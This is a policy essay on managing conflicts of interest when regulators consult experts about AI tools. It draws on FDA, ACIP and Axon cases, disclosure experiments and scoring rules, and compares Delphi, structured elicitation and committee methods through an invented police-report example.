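The main American example in education has funding from AI developers. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union planned to train 400,000 teachers over five years. It argued that teachers should learn to use the tools safely and have a say in how companies build them. That is reasonable, particularly as so few teachers get guidance from their schools.

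The funding still makes it harder to recruit an independent panel of teachers. A teacher who has taken the course may know more about AI than most colleagues, but the companies whose products are under review paid for the course. The teacher received no money, so a form that covers only personal payments would miss the connection, as the FDA's form often misses donations to patient groups.

The union's three funders compete with one another, and on drug committees ties to several competitors seemed to matter little. That finding would be more relevant to a choice between the three companies' products. It would not be reassuring if the question were whether schools should use generative AI at all, because all three companies would gain from a yes.

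In policing, the best-known source of advice was an AI ethics board that Axon, a vendor, set up for itself in 2018. It included academics, civil liberties advocates and people from law enforcement. The following year the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

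Axon's advisory board learned about products early enough to object, and the company sometimes took its advice. But the board could not stop the company, which chose the members and decided what to ask them. Axon later set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. A regulator could learn from such a council's members, but should hear from them directly, without the company choosing the questions.

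### What companies offer in return for a seat

Companies argue that they can see things outsiders cannot. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) quotes several members of the UK technology group. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, said the company monitors AI in live NHS use every day and has found that performance can change once a system is in routine use. A representative of Philips said evidence from real use can reveal risks that appear after a product's launch. The UK government had made a similar case earlier, promising in the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* to bring in experts from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

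Shuaib's argument is strong because a regulator needs this information and may have no other way to get it. The difficulty is that the commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices after approval, and Newton's Tree sells monitoring. The recommendation could still be right. The company was one of 31 organisations in its group, and the MHRA says the recommendation also responds to workshops with 78 members of the public.

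Steve Lee of ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, said that clear and proportionate rules would give companies the confidence to invest in the UK. This is a legitimate point about the cost of regulation, but companies could make it in a written submission.

A regulator can also get companies' data without giving them a seat on the committee. Under the EU's rules, the scientific panel member leading a task can request information from a developer with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. If the AI Office finds the request necessary and proportionate, the Commission sends it to the company. Only the panel members working on the task see the answer. The FDA takes a middle course, giving industry representatives a seat but no vote.

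However, keeping company staff off a committee does not make its evidence independent. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel's report warns about developers assessing their own systems, but relies heavily on developers' test scores for its claims about what AI can do. A panel with no company employees would have had much the same scores to work from.

Research suggests that committee seats account for only a small part of AI companies' influence. For the RAND study *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. They asked what regulatory capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too much.

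Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten influence through academic research, and nine control over information. Seven mentioned policymakers' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

These counts show how many experts thought of each channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample was small, and people who study AI policy may be more alert to industry influence than most. The study also covered the United States before the current administration took office, when the government still had more of its advisory committees. Even so, companies can use most of these channels without a committee seat. A committee with no company members could still spend its time on questions companies had raised, using research they had funded and data they had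 chosen to release.

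## Disclosure, exclusion and balance as ways to handle interests

Health agencies required declarations of interest, barred certain ties and balanced their committees long before the AI bodies did, so there is some evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of these rules. A regulator can also pay experts for accurate answers, which gives them a reason to be honest whatever their interests are.

### What a disclosure form catches

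Boyd and Bero (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, found no rigorous comparisons of different forms for declaring interests. They still recommend detailed checklists, because a short open question leaves each expert to decide what counts as an interest. Experts may judge this poorly, since researchers tend to accept that conflicts of interest are risky in general but not in their own case.

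Organisations differ in what they ask for. The last column of the table applies the choices to the report-drafting tool, with invented examples.

| Choice | How practice varies | A tie the narrower version could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Period | This calendar year, or the past five years and the next two | An officer has agreed to join the vendor next spring |
| Amount | Any amount, or only shares worth more than $10,000 | A police trainer owns $8,000 of the vendor's shares |
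| People | The expert alone, or also family and employer | The expert's department gets the software at a discount |
| Timing | Once, on appointment, or before each item | A lawyer starts advising the vendor halfway through the term |

Most of these questions are about money. NICE also asked its advisers whether a decision could affect their private practice, which comes close to asking about a professional stake. A regulator could ask every panellist what their occupation would gain or lose if the tool were approved. The officers would all give much the same answer, so their answers wouldn't help the regulator choose between them, but they would show readers the interest the officers share.

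Experts tend to disclose what the rules demand and little else. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, the 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues, covers 221 meetings of FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. In January 2002 the FDA began to require disclosure of the type of each tie, its value within a range, and whether it was with the company under review or a competitor. Each of these details appeared in at least 94% of later disclosures at meetings on specific products. But the FDA did not require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that gave it fell from 54% to 1%. The number of members with conflicts and the number who stepped aside hardly changed.

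The public also learned little about the members who did recuse themselves, meaning they withdrew from a matter because of a conflict. The transcripts give a reason for only 4 of 22 recusals. In one of those cases, the member had invented a competing product. After recusing himself, he spoke at the same meeting as a member of the public.

### Whether a warning makes advice safer

Disclosure is supposed to let people discount advice from someone with an interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in a laboratory. Volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. The researchers paid some advisers for getting volunteers to guess accurately and others for getting them to guess high. They told some of the volunteers whose advisers were paid for high guesses about this conflict of interest.

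Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their guesses averaged about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden.

Advisers who have disclosed an interest may feel free to exaggerate because the other person has been warned, or they may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect that person to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found evidence for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

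Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. A police chief who tells a committee about a consulting contract may therefore be harder to contradict, which is another reason to collect estimates privately.

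In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias under certain conditions. Koch and Schmidt found this when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found it when people could punish bad advisers, and Sah found it when professional norms required advisers to put clients first.

Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave a figure outside it, so the feedback exposed them as liars. Church and Kuang's system punished bad advisers automatically once the other person chose to impose penalties. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is good because most experts with a conflict of interest believe what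 they say.

The two sets of results are compatible if disclosure helps mainly when someone can check the advice. Nobody could check an officer's answer to the report question for years. The officer could say 20 or 120 errors in 1,000 and nobody could show that either figure was a lie, so the original coin-jar experiment is probably the better guide. Calibration questions would supply some of the missing feedback.

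In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars and let advisers build reputations. They report that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Regulators still have reason to ask experts about their interests. The experiments tested disclosure to people who received advice and had to allow for the conflict on their own. A regulator can use the same information to decide who gets a vote, or to publish separate medians for experts with and without ties.

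### Waivers, vacancies and a missing cardiologist

If regulators exclude experts with conflicts of interest, they don't have to decide how much to discount those experts' advice. The FDA used to exclude anyone who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, in an affected company. It could grant other people with conflicts a waiver to take part if it needed their expertise enough.

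In the 2001 to 2004 meetings, 28% of appearances by voting participants involved a disclosed conflict, but only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. When Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts, the margin usually became less favourable to the drug, but the result didn't change at any meeting. But at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was outside their sample, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market if members with ties to the makers had been excluded.

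Exclusion can also remove the person a committee most needs. No cardiologist was present when an FDA committee considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

In 2007 Congress limited how many conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could give. POGO (2011), a group that campaigns against government misconduct, argued that the limits were not keeping good experts away. Waivers had never exceeded 5%, below the cap of about 13%, and vacancies on the drug committees had been falling from a peak of 30%.

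Congress removed the limits in 2012. The vacancy rate across all FDA committees reached 24% in fiscal year 2012, according to *Conflict of Interest Reform* in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. It fell to a record low of 14% by the end of fiscal year 2013, according to Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*.

The looser rules may have made seats easier to fill, although vacancies on the drug committees were already falling under the strict rules and the FDA was not close to using up its waivers. Officials may have stopped approaching candidates who would have needed a waiver, in which case the low number of waivers is a poor measure of how many experts the law kept out. Cooper and Golec found that average expertise fell after Congress acted, which supports this explanation.

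*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) tracked two committees over 25 years. One advises the FDA and was subject to the 2007 law. The other, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines, and the FDA's limits did not cover it. The table gives the average share of a meeting's voting members who had a reported conflict.

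| Committee | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA vaccine committee | 9.1% | Under 1% | 1.9% |
| ACIP | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |

Conflicts on the FDA committee did not return to their old level after 2012. Conflicts also fell steeply on ACIP, so the law probably explains only part of the change. Greater public scrutiny may explain much of the rest. The two rows are not directly comparable, because the ACIP figures include past ties while the FDA figures count only waivers for current ones.

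Committee organisers have long complained that strict conflict-of-interest rules leave them with too few specialists. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, said in an older report that the rules had become so broad that they touched virtually every FDA adviser. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)*, the consultant Jim DiBiasi asks whether treating ten patients in a drug trial makes a doctor biased, and whether a trial's co-leader should be barred if she is one of the few experts in the world on a rare disease.

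How serious this is depends on the field. In Lurie and colleagues' data, conflicts affected 10% of appearances on the reproductive health committee and 51% on the anaesthetics committee. The figure was 20% or lower on seven of the 16 committees. Lurie and colleagues take this as a sign that efforts to limit conflicts work, but some fields may have more independent people to choose from.

Many police officers have never taken money from an AI vendor, so a regulator could exclude those who have without running short of people to consult. Excluding everyone whose department is a customer would be a mistake, because it would remove most of the officers who have used the vendor's tools.

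### Balance and separated roles

A regulator can include people with interests on a committee and try to balance them. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in the functions it has to perform. Balancing avoids having to decide who is biased, but opposite biases cancel only if they are of similar size, and the regulator has to know which sides exist. A committee of five supporters and five opponents of report-drafting software would have balanced opinions but might include no one who had written a police report.

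Interested groups can also take part without voting, as the FDA's industry representatives do. ACIP had 30 liaison organisations, many of them medical societies. Their representatives joined the working groups that reviewed studies and drafted recommendations, but only the appointed members voted. This gives a committee the specialists' knowledge, but the people who draft the wording can influence the result almost as much as those who vote. A regulator should therefore publish the drafts and say who wrote them.

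Medical guideline panels have gone furthest in separating evidence from judgement. Under the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards, members with conflicts of interest should be a minority and the chair should have none. The Guidelines International Network's 2015 principles allow experts with relevant conflicts to join the discussion but not to decide what to recommend. The American College of Chest Physicians put a research methods specialist without important conflicts in charge of each chapter of its 2012 guidelines on blood clots.

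For the report question, officers, defence lawyers and the vendor would explain how errors get into reports and what happens to those errors in court. A statistician, a retired judge and a few researchers with no police funding would question them and then make the estimates. The choice of chair matters because the chair decides who speaks and for how long, and often sums up the group's views.

These rules are sensible, but they are based more on reasoning than on tests. Boyd and Bero found no evidence on whether one way of managing conflicts leads to better decisions than another. Their main drawback, as Li's study of grant committees suggests, is that the people making decisions know less. Judges who depend on officers to explain report writing may not notice when an officer leaves something out.

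### Paying for honest probabilities

The rules so far deal with who takes part. A scoring rule instead changes what an expert gains from a particular answer. It is a formula that sets the expert's reward based on the probability they stated and what then happened. Under a proper scoring rule, experts earn the highest reward, on average, by stating their real belief. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

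Suppose the regulator asks how likely it is that more than 100 in 1,000 reports will contain an error that matters, and pays

$100 × (1 − (*x* − *q*)²),

where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the rate does exceed 100 and 0 if it doesn't. An officer privately thinks the chance is 30%.

| Stated probability | Paid if the rate exceeds 100 | Paid if it doesn't | Average payment the officer expects |
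|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | $51 | $91 | $79 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $75 |
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $70 |

The officer earns the most on average by answering honestly. An answer that differs from the officer's true estimate by *d* reduces the average payment by $100 × *d*², so a difference of 20 percentage points (*d* = 0.2) loses $4. If the regulator instead paid $100 times the probability the officer gave to whatever happened, an honest answer of 30% would earn $58 on average, while an answer of 0% would earn $70.

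The officer in this example cares only about the payment. Suppose instead that approving the tool would save the officer $2,000 worth of work, and that every 10 points the officer takes off the stated probability raises the chance of approval by half a percentage point. Understating the probability by 20 points now gains the officer an average of $20 and still costs only $4. The officer does best by stating 0%. To limit the understatement to five points, the regulator would have to raise the top payment from $100 to $1,000. For an expert who would gain $200,000 from approval, the top payment would have to be $100,000.

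Paying experts for accuracy is also difficult because a regulator may not learn the true error rate for years, and a payment that far off has little influence on today's answer. If nobody ever counts the errors, the regulator cannot tell which answers were accurate. It could pay for forecasts that it can score within months, but experts could still bias their other answers.

Paying experts for accuracy affects only their honesty and can't supply knowledge they lack. In the anchoring metastudy, paying people for accuracy did little to reduce the influence of an initial number on their answers. Experts who dislike risk may also move their answers towards 50%, because that makes the payment more certain.

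### Conflict rules as a weapon

A government can also use conflict-of-interest rules to remove advisers it dislikes. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who then ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists with EPA research grants from its advisory committees. Pruitt argued that people who depend on the agency's money cannot advise it independently. This argument has some merit, since an adviser may hesitate to contradict a funder.

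But the ban did not apply to scientists who worked for the industries the EPA regulates or took research funding from them. It therefore mainly affected university researchers, who often depend on public grants. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA had not properly explained why it now treated grants as a conflict when it had not done so before. The EPA dropped the ban that year.

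If an AI regulator barred everyone with a grant or a research agreement from a police agency, it would unintentionally exclude the criminologists who run trials of report-drafting tools, while police chiefs who had bought the tools could stay.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, went further on 9 June 2025, when he removed all 17 members of ACIP. The health department said this would restore public trust and protect the committee from conflicts of interest (HHS, 2025). It also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts, which was that the government could not otherwise have chosen a majority of the members until 2028.

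In an opinion article that HHS also published, Kennedy wrote that four of the eight members who voted on a rotavirus vaccine in 1997 had ties to companies developing competing ones, and that the vaccine was later withdrawn for safety reasons. That was a real failure, but it happened 28 years before the dismissals. Kennedy also wrote that most current members had received substantial funding from drug companies. The dismissal statement described no conflict involving any of them, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*.

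The article also said that 97% of members had left something out of their conflict forms. At his Senate hearing, Kennedy had said that 97% had conflicts, but an incomplete form does not necessarily hide a conflict. Think Global Health traces the number to a 2009 audit of forms that CDC advisers had submitted in 2007. The audit covered all of the CDC's advisory bodies, not just ACIP.

Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie found that the share of ACIP members with a reported conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. From 2016 on, an average of less than one voting member per meeting reported a conflict. The most common conflict was research funding, and fewer than 1% of members had consulting income, shares or royalties. Members reported these ties themselves, so the true figures could be higher. But ACIP already expected members to stay out of discussions and votes on any product for which they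 had a current conflict, so the government could have enforced that rule more strictly without dismissing anyone.

Kennedy's best argument is about professional stakes. He wrote that most members probably meant well but worked in a system of "industry-aligned incentives". Payment records can't disprove that. But if it were true, the remedy would be to appoint people who understand vaccines and come from outside that system.

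In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a federal judge found that at most six of the 15 members then on the committee appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The government replied that all of them had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research expertise. Choosing members had normally taken about two years, with open applications and a review committee, but this time the first new members were announced two days after the dismissals.

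Murphy concluded that the new committee probably violated the legal requirement for balance, suspended three of its votes and blocked 13 of the appointments. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) stresses that the ruling is preliminary. The government appealed the block on appointments. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported that at a hearing in October 2026 the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy had not explained the legal basis for the block. ACIP had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government said the committee lacked enough members to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines.

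To make its conflict rules harder to misuse, a regulator should write them before it appoints anyone and apply them equally to replacements. If it removes a member over a conflict, it should name the tie and explain why recusal would not be enough. It can also stagger members' terms so that no minister can replace most of a panel at once. A newly elected government may then have to work for years with advisers its predecessor chose, which was Kennedy's complaint.

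## One question taken through all three methods

Suppose a regulator puts the police-report question to the same 12 people in a Delphi survey, a structured elicitation and an advisory committee. Each person estimates how many of 1,000 AI-drafted reports will still contain an error that matters after officers have checked and filed them. The people, answers and results are invented to show how each method turns the same opinions into advice, but they don't show which method is most accurate.

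The 12 first give private estimates without a briefing pack. Each also says how many bad reports in 1,000 they would accept, which matters only when the committee votes.

| Experts (illustrative) | First estimates | Median | Median after second Delphi round | Most bad reports each would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 police officers | 15, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 31 | 50, 50, 40, 50 |
| 2 prosecutors | 40, 55 | 48 | 54 | 50, 40 |
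| 3 defence lawyers | 90, 120, 200 | 120 | 98 | 10, 20, 10 |
| 2 academics | 50, 70 | 60 | 56 | 60, 50 |
| 1 vendor employee | 5 | 5 | 17 | Not asked |
| All 12 | | 45 | 54 | |

### The Delphi survey

The organisers send everyone the median of 45, the spread of answers and the experts' anonymous reasons. Suppose each expert moves 0.3 of the way towards the median, as the doctors did in the English experiment, except for an officer and a prosecutor who both said 40. These two read a defence lawyer's comment about injuries that nobody mentions aloud, and raise their estimates to 55. The median rises to 54, but it would have stayed at 45 if they had moved like the others.

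The lawyer who said 200 had misread the question and counted errors that officers corrected before filing. Nobody in the survey can ask how the lawyer arrived at that number, so the lawyer revises it to 154 without discovering the mistake.

The result also depends heavily on who is chosen to take part. If the regulator had replaced the officers who said 15 and 20 with two more defence lawyers who said 90 and 120, the first median would have been 63 instead of 45.

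### The structured elicitation

Here the organisers use Cooke's method, with ten calibration questions. About a quarter of the experts in his studies scored at least 0.05 for calibration, so this example assumes that three of the 12 reach that score. The organisers give the other nine no weight.

| Expert (illustrative) | 5% value | 50% value | 95% value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 15 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
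| Prosecutor | 20 | 55 | 140 | 35% |
| Defence lawyer | 35 | 90 | 220 | 25% |

Pooling these three sets of probabilities gives a median of 59 reports in 1,000 with an error that matters, and a 23% chance that the number will exceed 100. Replacing two officers with two lawyers would change this result only if the lawyers scored well or the officers they replaced had.

The answer now depends on three people, which is its weak point. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends removing one expert at a time and recalculating. Without the lawyer, the median falls to 49, and without the officer it rises to 73. A regulator should publish that range next to the 59.

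### The advisory committee

The vendor's employee attends and answers questions but can't vote, like the industry representatives on FDA committees. That leaves 11 voters. During the discussion, someone asks the lawyer who said 200 how the number could be so high, and the lawyer realises the mistake and lowers it to 90.

The regulator then asks whether the tool is accurate enough to approve. Each member votes yes if their estimate is no higher than the number of bad reports they would accept. All four officers, one prosecutor and one academic vote yes, so the committee approves the tool 6 to 5. The lawyer's correction does not change the vote, because this lawyer would accept only 10 bad reports in 1,000.

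If the regulator had set the limit itself, at 100 in 1,000, the same members would have voted 10 to 1 in favour. Most of the disagreement in the 6 to 5 vote was therefore about how many errors to tolerate.

A figure in the briefing pack could also change the vote. Suppose the pack opens with the vendor's estimate of 5, and each member's estimate moves 35% of the way towards it, about as large an effect as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment. The second prosecutor's estimate falls from 55 to 38 and the second academic's from 70 to 47. Both are below the maximum those members would accept, so the committee approves the tool by 8 to 3.

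The Delphi survey gave 54, the structured elicitation 59 and the committee a narrow yes. The first two differ because the Delphi median counts every expert equally, while the structured elicitation gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The committee answered a different question, whose answer depended on both the error rate and each member's tolerance for errors.

### What the methods cost and how long they take

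Published cost figures are scarce and mostly old. EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) puts the cost of the agency's own structured elicitations at $200,000 to $2 million, and cites outside estimates of $100,000 to $1 million for elicitations with individual face-to-face interviews.

Preparation takes most of the time. EPA's estimates for defining the problem, hiring a contractor and choosing the experts add up to 11 to 20 months if none of these steps overlap, although some can. The sessions are short. EFSA's example of a Sheffield (SHELF) workshop lasts a day and a half, and *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives a range of half a day to three days for workshops using Cooke's method.

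EFSA allows five to ten weeks for each Delphi round, so two rounds would take 10 to 20 weeks. Organisers can go faster, as in the MIT and Queensland study of AI risks, which held three rounds in three consecutive months, not counting preparation. EFSA considers Delphi the least demanding method for experts, but the organisers cannot see how carefully each expert answers.

EFSA expects Cooke's method to need more resources than the others because somebody has to write the calibration questions. EFSA asks for at least ten per discipline, so a panel of officers, lawyers and academics might need 30 questions.

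The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016) reports that 1,009 US federal committees cost more than $367 million in fiscal year 2015 and held 7,421 meetings. That is about $364,000 per committee, or $49,000 per meeting. These averages are rough because the total includes committees that help award grants. GAO, the congressional watchdog, also later found that about 29% of the cost entries it checked for 11 committees did not match the agencies' own records.

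Software may make elicitation cheaper. Watson, Smith and Rodriguez Perez (2026) report in *A Digital Platform for Structured Expert Elicitation* that their online system cut elicitations from months to weeks and lowered costs. They developed the system and give no cost figures, so a regulator should ask for a quote before relying on lower costs.

### The three methods compared

In the table, "direct" means the evidence comes from a consultation about AI. "Other field" means it comes from elsewhere, such as medicine or research funding, and "argument" means the judgement rests on reasoning alone.

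| | Delphi survey | Structured elicitation | Advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against anchoring | Good in the first round, weaker once experts see others' numbers (other field) | Good if experts answer before they see any figures (argument) | Weak if members vote in turn, better if they vote at once (other field) |
| Protection against a shared professional stake | Weak, because the mix of professions still drives the result (other field) | Partial, because calibration questions can expose a shared lean but not correct it (argument) | Weak, because members favour proposals from specialties like their own (other field) |
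| Protection against financial ties | Weak, because anonymity hides ties from the other experts (argument) | Partial, because a high scorer can still shade the target answer (argument) | Partial, because members can declare ties or step aside, but some ties still predict votes (other field) |
| Ability to surface private knowledge | Fair if experts write full reasons (other field) | Good with a discussion, poor without one (other field) | Good, as when a federal defender described unwritten court rulings on AI evidence (direct) |
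| Public accountability | Moderate, with public results but anonymous answers (direct) | Moderate, with a public method but no names on the answers (other field) | High if meetings and records are open (other field) |
| Time and cost | About a month per round at the fastest (direct) | Weeks or months of experts' time for a large model (direct) | About $364,000 a year for an average US committee (other field) |
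| Fitness for value questions | Can map disagreement but not settle it (argument) | Poor, because no later count can score the answers (argument) | Best of the three if it includes the people affected (direct, but from one workshop) |

None of the nine judgements about protection rests on direct evidence. Even in health care, where structured elicitation is more common, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) found little or no empirical evidence for choosing one protocol over another. They also point out that weighting can give the most influence to experts who are well informed but biased, like the sergeant who scores highly but slants an answer.

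A committee's accountability depends on the law and on whether anyone convenes it. CSPI's *Strengthening advisory committees for public health* lists what US law requires of federal committees, including open meetings, 15 days' notice and public minutes. But the FDA held 38 committee meetings in 2024 and 11 from January to early November 2025, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. EPA notes that these requirements do not apply if a contractor sets up and controls an elicitation. An agency that uses a contractor this way should therefore publish the elicitation's records voluntarily.

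### A combined procedure

A regulator can use structured elicitation to estimate the error rate and a committee to decide how many errors are acceptable. The Delphi method adds anonymous feedback between rounds.

1. Write a question that can be resolved. EPA recommends imagining a clairvoyant who knows the future and asking whether this person could give a single number without asking what the question means. The report question would fail until it named the version of the tool, the police departments, the period and who decides whether an error matters. Test the wording on three to five people who will not be on the panel, as EFSA suggests for Delphi surveys.

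2. Ask everyone to declare their interests before choosing the panel. The form should cover the expert's employer and occupation as well as personal payments. Hire a neutral facilitator from outside the agency if the question is contentious.

3. Recruit from opposed interests. EFSA advises asking each expert to suggest "counter-experts" who disagree with them. Give the vendor's employee the role of adviser, who explains how the tool works but gives no estimate. In EFSA's worked example a food importer has a similar role, although there the reason is that the importer may never have measured the bacteria in question.

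4. Collect private estimates before anyone sees a briefing figure. Ask for a range and a middle value, and keep these first answers unchanged. The briefing pack can follow.

5. Score the experts on calibration questions, preferably in the same supervised session. Hanea and Nane warn that the background reading must not contain those answers. They also advise against putting the people who help to write the questions on the panel. Calculate the result with performance weights and with equal weights, and investigate if the two differ widely.

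6. Discuss the differences, as in the IDEA protocol, without showing who gave which estimate. The vendor's adviser can answer technical questions but should leave before the experts estimate again.

7. Ask for a second private estimate and a reason for any change.

8. Publish the results by affiliation, with medians from both rounds and a list of the experts. EFSA's example for Cooke's method publishes names and individual answers but doesn't say who gave which answer. In a small panel, a median for two prosecutors could reveal what each of them said. The regulator should recruit at least four people from each group or get their permission to publish.

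9. Hand the value question to a public committee that includes people whom the errors could hurt, such as crime victims and people who have faced charges. Give it the estimates and ask how many bad reports in 1,000 are too many. Members should write down a number privately, discuss it, and then vote at the same time.

10. Check the answer against outcomes later. If the true rate is 60 in 1,000, comparing a random sample of 400 reports with the footage and case files would typically give a 95% interval of about 37 to 83. That would show that both the officers' first median of 25 and the defence lawyers' 120 were wrong. It could not tell the Delphi survey's 54 from the structured elicitation's 59, because narrowing the interval to 10 either side would take about 2,200 reports. The results can also become calibration questions for the next panel.

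EPA advises against an elicitation when good data already exist, when the answer would not affect the decision, or when the problem is more political than technical.

### Changes for medicine, law and education

In medicine, calibration questions should be easier to find, because hospitals hold past cases with confirmed diagnoses. The organisers could ask how many of 500 scans from these cases a tool misread, and keep the answer hidden. In the United States, they can check doctors' declarations of interest against the Open Payments database. The panel for a tool that reads scans should include radiologists, who might lose work to it, and the doctors who would get results sooner. For a disease so rare that only a few specialists know it, Soares and colleagues suggest methods built around discussion, because the experts can learn from one another.

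Lawyers will have fewer cases to draw on because client confidentiality limits what they can describe. A regulator could create calibration questions by paying two lawyers to check a sample of AI-drafted contracts. It can easily find people with opposed interests, since law firms may lose fees to the software while companies that buy legal work would pay less for it. People who can't afford a lawyer should help decide how many errors are acceptable, because their alternative may be no legal help.

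For schools, what pupils learn matters most, so the question should specify a test that pupils take without AI. A full answer may take a school year, but trials of lesson-planning tools lasted only about ten weeks, so their results could serve as calibration questions much sooner. The declaration form should ask who paid for a teacher's AI training as well as who paid the teacher. Parents and older pupils should have seats on the committee that decides how much lost practice is acceptable in return for saved time.

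### What to keep when money is short

A regulator with little money should ask fewer questions rather than remove safeguards against bias. EPA warns that cutting those safeguards to save money would generally be a mistake. For their model of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues sensibly did not ask experts about attack steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, since AI could hardly raise those rates further.

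The parts to keep are a clear question, declared interests, experts from opposing sides, private estimates made before any figures are shared, separate results for each group and a later check. None of these needs special software. Eight experts giving three hours each would cost $3,600 at an assumed $150 an hour, plus staff time. They could answer by email, meet once by video and then answer again.

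Performance weights are the first thing to drop because the calibration questions take a lot of work, although dropping them reduces accuracy somewhat. In a 2019 version of their study, Cooke and colleagues found that pooling everyone's probabilities equally improved the middle estimate by 29% compared with averaging the experts' middle numbers, while performance weights improved it by 58%. The gap was narrower in the published version. For decisions with little time or money, Soares and colleagues suggest the UK Medical Research Council's protocol, which normally asks each expert separately and weights them equally. It leaves out discussion among the experts, so the regulator should test the wording of the questions carefully and phone anyone whose answer looks strange.

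The regulator can also train its own staff to run elicitations. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes 12 courses for EFSA's staff and experts and for experts from EU countries, including training in a semi-formal method that an existing working group can use. A regulator that already has an advisory committee could start at its next meeting by asking members to write down their estimates before they open the briefing pack.
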